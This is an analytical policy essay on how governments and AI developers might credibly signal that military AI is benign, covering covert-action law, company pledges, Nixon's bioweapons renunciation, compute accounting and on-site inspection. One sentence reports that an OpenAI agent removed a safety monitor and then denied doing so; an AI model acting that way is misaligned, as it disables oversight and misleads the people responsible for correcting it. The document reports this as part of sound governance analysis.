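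Patell and Guest suggest a narrow law that would make the president consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. Its wording would need care, because an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. A 2014 bill that never became law would not have covered such a strike, since it applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week.

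Covert action is a bigger gap, since a government could use AI to cripple a rival's networks without admitting it. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins. But in extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice to eight senior members, and can extend that limit after 180 days. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires only that the president inform the committees "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest think these exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. They propose a fixed deadline, an end to the 180-day extension, and notice to more committees when the action could amount to a use of force.

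They would make a similar change to special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons projects. The defense secretary can waive normal reporting to Congress for some of these programmes and brief only a few committee leaders and staff. Congress or the Pentagon could bar such waivers for AI-derived weapons.

A rival should give laws like these more weight than a memorandum because they would also bind the next president, whose intentions may differ. They would not help if Congress and the president both wanted dominance. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. They cite Takei (2025), who concluded from a survey experiment that fear of public disapproval can make assurances credible, but it is easier to disapprove in a survey than to turn against a government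 that has just won. Even after reading the law, a foreign government might never learn whether the secret briefings took place.

### What Washington and Beijing have declared

Public statements from 2025 and 2026 are much closer to the vague column. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Trump administration called its AI plan that July *Winning the Race*. Its National Security Strategy, published in November, said that AI "will decide the future of military power". In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen compare this line with Vladimir Putin's 2017 warning that the leader in AI will rule the world. The 2026 National Defense Strategy was milder and raised the prospect of a "decent peace" on terms favourable to Americans that China could also accept.

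A Chinese analyst who takes all of this at face value will conclude that AI can bring military dominance and that the United States means to achieve it first, though a government that wanted only commercial leadership might have written the same things. Those two conclusions are close to two of the three beliefs that Patell and Guest think a rival must hold before it attacks.

Chinese leaders talk more about shared benefit. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global plan for governing AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Foreign minister Wang Yi said in October 2026 that AI should remain under human control and serve "common prosperity", according to People's Daily Online's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Their language for domestic audiences is more competitive. In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals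 for the next five-year plan called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry.

The friendlier language has not convinced American hawks. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China favours limits on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. The paper offers little direct evidence about Chinese plans for AI and relies mostly on China's record in trade. Still, the suspicion is hard to refute from China's statements alone, since a country that was behind and meant to cheat would also call for cooperation.

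The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

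The signals were still mixed at the Shenzhen summit in November. Xi Jinping called for China and the United States to ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the relationship.

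The closest thing to a specific pledge came the day after the summit, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" could mean choosing each target or approving a week of strikes in advance. Outsiders would struggle to spot a breach, because a strike looks the same to them whether an officer or a program picked the target. The agreement also addresses the fear of an accident more than the fear of conquest, since a general could order a first strike planned by AI without breaking it.

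### Companies that changed their minds

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said that some national-security work was compatible with its mission. By mid-2025, it was among the developers with Pentagon awards.

Google made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together, including on national security.

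Neither company had to break its promise, because each could rewrite it without outside consent. A penalty for breach alone is therefore inadequate, since the sender can amend the policy before acting. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Two companies are a very small sample, but a rival using Google's record as a rough guide would put the chance of such a pledge lapsing at around 15 per cent a year.

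Developers now also publish model specifications, which describe how they intend their AI to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains "red-line principles" that forbid anyone from using its models, in any deployment, to facilitate severe harms such as war crimes, terrorism, mass surveillance or the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons. In October 2026 the company reorganised the Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. However, OpenAI now lets users override a rule about controlling side effects.

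The Spec has gaps as a commitment to a foreign government. Its red lines are fairly clear about weapons of mass destruction, but they do not mention planning a lawful air strike, analysing intelligence or running a military supply chain. If the armed forces used a model on a classified network, outsiders could not check its behaviour. OpenAI writes the Spec and says it will keep updating it, so the red lines last only as long as the company wants them to. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

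Patell and Guest want such documents to include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter and the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. A model trained on that principle should refuse to help subjugate another state. They think the text would be a useful signal even if American officials could easily bypass it. That seems optimistic, since an aggressive government would lose nothing by allowing text it could bypass.

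Their proposals for how the government itself uses AI are more promising. Auditors would check any removal of the restriction, few people would have access to unrestricted versions, and changes to the specification would go through a public process. Spending on making models follow their specifications would be weaker evidence of benign purpose, because developers want obedient models anyway.

### What could hold a company to its word

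A company could make its pledge harder to drop by putting it in its corporate charter. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, changing the charter generally requires votes of both the board and the shareholders. The company could go further and issue a special share that lets an outside foundation veto changes to that clause. Some AI developers are already public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. That status alone does little to protect the pledge, because directors can easily decide that national defence is a public benefit.

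A contract would give another party the right to sue. The company could promise a foreign customer or an insurer a large fixed payment if it removed the clause, and could agree to give a year's notice of any change. However, courts might refuse to enforce a contract that kept a company from serving its own government, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might choose to pay and remove the clause anyway.

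Consumer law offers limited protection against a company reversing its policy. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, but a company that openly announces a new policy for the future is not usually deceiving anyone. A statute barring the armed forces from buying AI for a named purpose would do more, because it would bind the buyer, which is the party the rival fears, and cover every supplier at once. Without such a statute, even a perfect company charter may not be enough, because the Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers.

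### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without a treaty and without asking for anything in return. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* quotes him renouncing "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate". The policy covered development, production and stockpiling as well as use.

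Even with this wording, it was unclear whether the new policy covered toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, because chemists can make some of them too. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the change to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had lobbied against the programme.

The United States was giving up an advanced biological weapons capability. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air test site at Dugway in Utah, and a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas that made the agents and loaded them into bombs and spray tanks. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the government destroyed the stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted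 facilities. Much of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre, and part of Pine Bluff became a toxicology laboratory.

Nixon allowed defensive research to continue, and the army carried on with it at Fort Detrick, although the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) says he stopped all research. Continuing was reasonable, because a country without germ weapons still needs vaccines against them. But defensive researchers grow the same organisms as weapons makers, so Soviet analysts might have been satisfied that the factory and the bombs were gone and still have wondered about the laboratory.

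At first, diplomacy seemed to prove Nixon right. Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its opposition. American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev had approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The state later hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The government did not admit to the programme until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

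Some Soviet officials appear to have thought that Nixon's renunciation was a fraud, and American intelligence encouraged this belief. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general working as a double agent for the United States, fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. The Soviet leadership stepped up its own work in January 1973, around the time the reports arrived. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas argue in their history of the Soviet programme that officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the Americans were doing the same. They write that the deception may even have led to the "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012).

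Disbelief is a weaker explanation for the programme as a whole. The Soviet Union had been developing germ weapons for decades before 1969, and Brezhnev's government approved the expansion about a year before the burst of activity in 1973, although other false reports may have reached Moscow earlier. Public Soviet accusations against the United States are poor evidence of what officials thought, because internal Communist Party documents from 1953 show that the leadership knew its claims about American germ warfare in Korea were false.

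The Soviet Union also had other motives for its programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had persuaded senior officials that genetic engineering could produce new weapons while Soviet biology caught up with the West. The treaty had no inspections, so cheating carried little risk. And for a government that wanted an advantage, believing Nixon was also a reason to expand, because the Soviet Union would then have no American competition. These motives probably drove the programme, and disbelief in Nixon's declaration enlarged parts of it, especially the work on anthrax.

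Even a Soviet official who fully believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons could have drawn only a limited conclusion from it about American intentions. Nixon's advisers had told him the weapons were unnecessary, and the United States still had its nuclear arsenal. An aggressive government might have made the same choice to save money and trouble.

The renunciation lasted as a commitment, though. Nixon's successors kept to it, the treaty gave it legal force, and in 1990, while the Soviet programme was still running, an American law made it a crime to develop or possess biological weapons.

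## Publishing how computing power is used

An AI developer could publish a compute account, a statement of how many chips it controls and what it used them for over a given period. This would give outsiders figures of a kind that Soviet analysts lacked after Nixon renounced biological weapons, when they had to guess what the scientists still working at Fort Detrick were doing. A well-checked account can put an upper limit on how large a secret project could be, but it is much weaker evidence about the purpose of the work it lists.

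### What the account would contain

Here is an account that an invented developer might publish. The percentages are shares of chip-hours.

| Line | Entry | What the developer would have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Chips controlled | 1,000,000 at 14 named sites | Whether rented chips count, and how to compare chips of different speeds |
| Serving customers | 48% | Whether ministries that buy the ordinary product belong here |
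| Experiments | 27% | When an experiment becomes a training run |
| Final training runs | 12% | Which models |
| Government work | 3% | Whether this includes secret contracts and subcontractors |
| Idle or under repair | 10% | Who decides that a chip is idle |
| Period | July to September 2026 | Whether the figures are averages |
| Checked by | An outside auditor, accurate to within 3% of the total | What the auditor could see |

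The reporting period matters because a yearly average can hide a sudden burst of work. A yearly figure of "government work, 3%" could mean 30,000 chips working all year or all million chips working for 11 days. A rival worried about such a burst would want monthly figures, or the highest share in any week.

A developer could also easily understate the figure for government use without meaning to. If an intelligence agency used the model through a cloud company's ordinary service, that use would probably appear under "serving customers", because the developer might not know who the user was.

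### What developers disclose in 2026

None of the leading developers publishes such a ledger, but parts of one are now public. The richest source is the prospectus that Anthropic released in October 2026, ahead of selling shares. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, used chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and had committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two writers may have counted different things, since adding the SpaceX deals ($120.5 billion) and the new data-centre leases ($125.2 billion) to Forlini's range gives $788 billion to $813 billion.

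Spending is a poor measure of how many chips a developer has. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the company's expense for the first half of the year. The third quarter alone cost more, $9.863 billion, according to the research firm Sacra, but that included $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. A rival that tracked only spending would overestimate how fast Anthropic's computing power had grown. It also could not work out what share of that power serves customers by comparing revenue with compute costs, because those costs cover other work too, according to Sacra.

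Locations are just as hard to determine because Anthropic rents most of its capacity. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, contrasts the company's small spending on property and equipment in the first half of the year with the leases it had signed but not yet begun. Its suppliers disclose some details in their own filings. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that the two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear there only within larger totals, while SpaceX itemises a smaller one at $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters. Martin Cid Magazine noted that SpaceX does not say how many chips that buys. If a chip rents for $2 to $4 an hour, which is a guess, the payment would cover about 430,000 to 860,000 chips.

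A securities filing still deserves more trust than a press release, because American law penalises companies that mislead investors. But the law protects investors, who care about large sums. If a company spent $200 million (the ceiling of the Pentagon's AI awards) on military computing in one quarter, it would add only 2 per cent to a bill the size of Anthropic's latest one. A foreign analyst would also know that American securities law lets the head of a security agency, acting on presidential authority, excuse a company in writing from its usual duty to keep accurate books.

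Research reports can give more precise figures for single models. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 gave the training compute of its largest model as 3.8×10^25 operations. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, and warned that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. OpenAI declined to give such figures for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety, and most leading American developers have since been similarly guarded.

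Laws require some disclosure, but mostly to governments rather than the public. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks. The developer must notify the European Commission and keep records of training compute and energy use. Officials can request these records, but rival governments cannot. A California law that took effect in January 2026 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but not how they allocate their chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order came closer to requiring that information, since companies had to report the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

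Outsiders fill some of the gaps with estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates training compute from published details about chips, running time and model size, and uses satellite images and building permits to track large data centres. In 2025 it estimated that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the research money paid for experiments and other work that outsiders never saw, rather than the final training of models that OpenAI released.

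These estimates have wide margins of error, but the developer did not choose them. If they agree with the developer's account, they are partly independent evidence for it, although the estimators often have to start from figures that the developer or its suppliers released.

### Thirty thousand chips in doubt

The invented developer's account is accurate to within 3 per cent, so up to 30,000 of its million chips could be doing something it has not declared. Suppose each can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they could perform:

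30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 9×10^25 operations.

That is nine times the EU's threshold but far less than a frontier run uses. Epoch estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 operations, more than five times what the missing chips could do. Epoch had earlier found that the compute used to train the largest models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. If that pace continued after Grok 4, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use around 4×10^27 operations, and the undeclared run would be about 2 per cent of that size.

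An account this accurate could therefore rule out a secret training run as large as those at the frontier, but it could miss a smaller run that was still dangerous. Training methods also keep improving. Epoch's researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. On that trend, a run of 9×10^25 operations would be as effective as Grok 4's training by early 2027. A secret team inside a leading developer would have the newest methods from the start.

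The account would have to be accurate to about 0.3 per cent, or some 3,200 chips, to bring the undeclared run below the EU's threshold. Even then, the developer could copy the weights of a declared model and fine-tune them in secret with little computing power.

### What a perfect account would leave out

Even if the account is entirely accurate, a rival who reads "final training runs, 12%" learns that the developer used 120,000 chips to train models, but not what the models are for. The entry would be the same for a customer-service product or a military system.

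DeepSeek's figures show that the later, more revealing stages of training might barely register in published totals of computing use. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, of which the fine-tuning after pre-training took only about 5,000. A million similar chips could supply those 5,000 hours in 18 seconds. Developers now use far more computing power for this stage, so V3 is an extreme case by current standards, but adapting a finished model to one military task could still take relatively little.

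Changes from one period to the next might reveal more. A developer preparing a sprint might take chips away from customers, so that training's share of computing power jumped from 12 to 40 per cent. But a purely commercial company would do the same before an important product launch, and a rival would have to decide which it was seeing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls training compute a feasible warning indicator, not a measure of capability. He notes that a developer can gain new abilities without another training run by letting a finished model use more computing power on each problem. That extra work might appear in the ledger as experiments or even as customer service.

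As evidence of intentions, the account has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the earlier sales records. It is more useful in support of other claims. Brundage argued in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* (2024) that without effective oversight of compute, large organisations will remain under suspicion even if they can show that some of their projects are benign. In the earlier example of a developer that claims it cannot use its model against the rival, one in five aggressive senders could cheat, partly by hiding a second system. If a complete compute account cut that to one in ten, the likelihood ratio would rise from 4.5 to 9, and the risk that the sender was aggressive would fall from about 5 per cent to 2.7 per cent. The total is the most useful part of the account for a rival that fears a hidden project.

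### How an outsider could check the figures

Most writers on verifying how computing power is used assume a treaty, but a developer could adopt some of their methods alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier must confirm both that the declared uses are accurate and that there are no undeclared ones, whether on known chips or at hidden sites. A cheat will target the easiest check to beat, so a scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

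Narrow positive claims are easier to prove. A developer can show that 480,000 chips served customers without a search for hidden sites, which it would need in order to show that it did nothing else.

**Chip inventories** let inspectors check the published total of computing power. Inspectors would follow random samples of chips from manufacture to disposal, using identifying marks that are hard to forge and perhaps cameras that show whether anyone has moved the chips. Chips already in use are harder to track because inspectors would have to reconstruct where they had been and who had owned them.

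Power data can show that chips were running, but not directly how much work they did. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical speed that goes into useful operations, can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. In one method, the checker calculates how many chip-hours the developer's declared operations should have taken at a high but realistic utilisation, then compares the result with the metered chip-hours.

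The invented developer's account is sensitive to the utilisation figure. At 40 per cent utilisation, 120,000 chips would perform about 3.7×10^26 operations in 90 days. If the engineers had secretly reached 50 per cent, 96,000 chips could have done the same work, leaving 24,000 free for other uses. A cautious checker could assume 50 per cent, but then an honest developer that managed only 40 would seem to be hiding 24,000 chips. Uncertainty about this one line of the account uses up most of the 3 per cent margin, which suggests that 3 per cent is optimistic. Baker and colleagues suggest that the checker could help an honest developer reach the assumed efficiency. They accept that this would mean transferring technology, which a rival would probably be reluctant to do.

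**Usage logs** record which job ran on which chips. To let a checker test them, the developer would save copies of a model during training, and the checker would repeat random stretches of the run on chips it trusted. If the results were close to the saved copies, the declared run probably took place. But a dishonest developer could hide ready-made results in the training data or code. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such tricks among the unsolved problems.

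With **cryptographic attestation**, a chip with suitable security features could produce the evidence itself by signing a certificate that records the code and data it had used. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) combines such features with cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from a file. It does not reveal the file, but it can later be used to prove that nobody has changed it.

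A developer could start using cryptographic commitments on its own by publishing one for its logs every week. If a rival challenged its account of how it had used its computing power a year later, the developer could open the logs to a neutral checker and prove that it had not changed them since publishing the commitments. This would not prove that the logs were accurate to begin with. To confirm that, the checker would need records directly from meters or secure chips.

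| Method | What it tests | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Financial audits, staff interviews, whistleblower schemes | Whether money and people's accounts fit the declaration | Usable now, but a small, loyal team might deceive them |
| Satellite images and other intelligence | Where large sites are and roughly how big | In use now, but poor at showing what the chips do |
| Power meters | When equipment runs | Meters exist; precise conversion into operations does not |
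| Sampling of chip inventories | The total number of chips and their locations | Familiar inspection methods, but no system that covers all existing chips |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a declared run took place | Tried in research; defences against fakes are incomplete |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Whether chips did undeclared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
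| Signed records from the chips themselves | The code and data used | Some chips have the basic features, but they are probably hackable |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that a few years of serious effort could make verification possible. They rely partly on confidential computing, a set of chip features that lets two parties run an agreed test on private data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about the existing features, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. If a flaw were built into the chips, the owner might have to replace them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000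 each would cost $120 billion.

Both groups think that separate devices attached to existing chips would be easier to secure, and Harack and colleagues suggest that engineers might produce some within months. Daley was still cautious in August 2026, calling it conjecture that a monitor could learn whether a state was complying without also learning its secrets. Any fuller form of access would increase the risk of exposing those secrets.

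For now, the people who run the machines may be the best check on false accounts of how computing power is used. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and a developer that lied about a large project would have to keep many such people from exposing it. They expect projects to involve fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

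OpenAI's experience shows how a promise to dedicate a share of computing power can go wrong without records of how that power is used. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to the promised 20 per cent and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. His sources were also unsure whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little at first and most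 of it at the end.

When five senators asked OpenAI about its pledge that summer, the company replied that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company. OpenAI may have believed this, but the 2023 wording tied the compute to one research problem. The broader reading also made the promise very hard to break, since a developer can describe much of its ordinary product work as safety. A promise to keep military work below 3 per cent would have the same weakness if the developer decided what counted as military.

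OpenAI had not published its total compute, a timetable or the share the team received, and it had not named an auditor. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked. The announcement itself was weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions, because a company with no plan to follow through could have made it just as easily.

### Japan's plutonium reports

Japan has for decades published a much better kind of account of its plutonium, which a government could use in bombs. Every year its Atomic Energy Commission reports how much separated plutonium the country owns and where it is. At the end of 2024 the total was about 44.4 tonnes, with 8.6 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France, where plants had extracted it from Japanese reactor fuel. A 2003 policy also requires the owners to publish plans for using plutonium before they separate more of it, stating the amount, the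 intended reactors and the timing.

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Japan's nuclear material and has long concluded that all of it remains in peaceful use. No AI developer can yet back its account of how it uses computing power with comparable inspections.

The reports have still caused arguments about definitions. In 2014 it emerged that Japan had left 640 kilograms of plutonium out of its declarations to the agency for two years. The plutonium was in fresh fuel that engineers had loaded into a reactor in 2011 and later removed unused. Japanese officials said that fuel inside a reactor counted as being in use. By the agency's rule of thumb of 8 kilograms a bomb, the plutonium was enough for 80 bombs. The inspectors had known where it was all along, but the story gave China's foreign ministry a new reason to criticise Japan.

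China mainly questions why Japan holds so much plutonium, not whether its figures add up. In 2015 China's disarmament ambassador, Fu Cong, told a UN committee that Japan had far more plutonium than it needed, enough for over a thousand warheads, and that some Japanese politicians wanted nuclear weapons. At 8 kilograms per bomb, the stock inside Japan is enough for about a thousand. Japan has also fallen short of its stated plans for using the plutonium. Its utilities once planned to burn plutonium fuel in 16 to 18 reactors by 2010, but only four of the reactors that restarted after the 2011 Fukushima disaster have used it. In 2016 the government decided to scrap Monju, an experimental reactor meant to help create a long-term use for plutonium.

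A later government can abandon a plan to burn plutonium in a reactor. In December 2025 Japanese media quoted an unnamed official in the prime minister's office as saying that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government repeated its policy against them, but China's foreign ministry treated the remark as a sign of what Japan might do. Accurate accounts of Japan's plutonium could not settle the dispute, because they describe the stock and its current purpose, and China was objecting to what Japan could do with it later. Accurate accounts of an AI model's current purpose likewise cannot rule out later uses of its finished weights, which are also much easier to copy.

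China's objections are imperfect evidence of what its officials believe, since they have other reasons to criticise Japan. China also agreed to publish its own civilian plutonium holdings each year, but its last declaration covered 2016. The United States, an ally that doesn't fear a Japanese attack, was also uneasy about the size of Japan's stock. Under American pressure, Japan said in 2018 that it would reduce its holdings and not let them rise above their level at the time, about 47 tonnes. Reducing the stock would address the complaint better than publishing a more detailed report, but by the end of 2024 Japan had cut it by less than 3 tonnes.

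## Inviting foreign observers

An AI developer or government that wanted something like Japan's inspections could invite foreign observers without waiting for a treaty. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) would class the invitation as a confidence-building measure, its term for steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent accidental war. But a host acting alone decides who comes, what they see and when, so its rival will wonder what it left out.

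### What the host decides

Officials from the rival state would be the most useful guests, because the host wants to change their beliefs. They are also the most likely to report to an intelligence service. Neutral scientists are safer to admit, but the rival has to trust their competence and their honesty. An ally's institute is the easiest to admit, since the ally may already share the host's secrets, but it is the least convincing to a rival, since the ally may also share the host's aims. As a compromise, the host could let the rival pick the visitors from countries that both sides consider neutral.

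Surprise visits achieve less at a data centre than at a weapons factory. Workers might need weeks to make an anthrax plant pass for a vaccine plant, but a data centre operator can replace one computing job with a harmless one in minutes. Inspectors who arrive with an hour's notice would mainly find physical evidence, such as undeclared racks of chips or a guarded room missing from the floor plan.

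The number of visits can matter a great deal. In early 1963, as Daley recalls, Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' estimates. The treaty the two sides signed that year did not cover underground tests.

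Those two numbers would give very different results for the invented developer with 14 named sites. Suppose it hides a forbidden project at one site and inspectors choose sites at random. Visiting three different sites would give them a 21 per cent chance of reaching the right one, and visiting seven would give them a 50 per cent chance. In the earlier example, a penalty of 50 deterred an aggressive sender only if detection was certain. With three visits the penalty would have to be about 233, and with seven it would have to be 100. These figures assume that the inspectors would recognise the project. If the host chose the sites, the chance of detection would fall to almost nothing, and no penalty would be large enough.

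The host must also decide what the visitors may publish. It can reasonably remove trade secrets, but if it can edit the report freely, readers learn only that the host found the result acceptable. The visitors could instead agree beforehand on the questions they will answer, and keep the right to publish a list of every request the host refused.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What visitors could learn | Claim it supports | What they would still not know |
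|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Roughly how many chips the site holds | None directly, though it backs up a published total | What the chips are computing |
| Logs | Which jobs ran, and for whom | The run serves commercial ends | Whether the logs are complete |
| Staff | Whether people's accounts agree, and who gives the orders | The run serves commercial ends; to a lesser extent, there is no strategic aim now | What managers have kept from their staff |
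| Model tests | What the model can do | We could not use it against you, if the model fails despite experts' best efforts | What it could do after more fine-tuning, and what other models can do |
| Training data | What work the developer prepared the model for, mostly from the fine-tuning data | The run serves commercial ends | What data the developer keeps elsewhere |

The promise not to use a model against the rival concerns the future, so a single visit cannot support it, but regular visits can do so indirectly by making a breach easier to detect.

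Such visits would not require new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The strictest grade of audit it describes is not yet feasible. Such an audit would combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring, signed records from the chips and the destruction of some chips to examine them.

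Even a perfect inspection covers only the site inspectors enter. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats watching declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones as three separate problems, and a visit addresses only the first. An aggressive government with a second project elsewhere could give visitors full access to its commercial data centre without exposing that project.

### Transparency against security

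Governments often refuse to open their sites even when openness would help them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state might arm in secret while another tries to find out. A deal between them requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal.

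Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. The least openness that would satisfy the visiting state may therefore be more than the host can safely allow, in which case no deal is possible. If inspectors could learn only about compliance, the two states could always find a level of openness that worked, however tempting it was to cheat.

A unilateral visit can backfire for the same reason. In the running example, the rival holds back as long as the risk of aggression is 10 per cent or less. Suppose its inspectors notice where a data centre keeps its transformers and cooling pumps, and this cuts the cost of an attack from 10 to 6. The rival will then tolerate a risk of only 6 per cent. A visit with a likelihood ratio of 3 lowers the risk from 20 per cent to 7.7 per cent, which would have been enough under the old threshold, but the new one requires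 a ratio of nearly 4.

Iraq refused to take that kind of risk. By 1996 it had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction, but it planned to resume once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American analysts knew how well Iraq had hidden earlier programmes, so the lack of evidence of new ones did little to reassure them, and the United States invaded in 2003.

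A rival should therefore be careful about treating a refusal as an admission of guilt. In the running example, the absence of an expected signal raised the risk from 20 to 64 per cent. If fear of spying kept half of all restrained senders from giving the signal, its absence would raise the risk only to 26 per cent.

The danger to the host depends on what other secrets it keeps at the site observers visit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which could happen quickly at any of many military bases. Pre-training is more like the first activity and fine-tuning more like the second. This makes it harder to show benign purpose, because fine-tuning reveals more about purpose than pre-training does.

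They also expect a country to give up less by allowing inspections if it has a free press and civilian firms own the sites. By that reasoning, an American developer would give up less than a Chinese one by admitting foreign observers, unless the American developer did secret government work in the same building.

### Answering one question and no others

Better monitoring technology could reduce the need for on-site inspections, but Daley argues that it can also leave less room for agreement. A system that can detect a forbidden training run from chip-use data may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. A host that fears this will hand over less data. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which hawks in the rival country can use to demand more access, and those demands make the host more afraid of spying. The host must also consider what future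 AI systems might extract from the data it hands over today.

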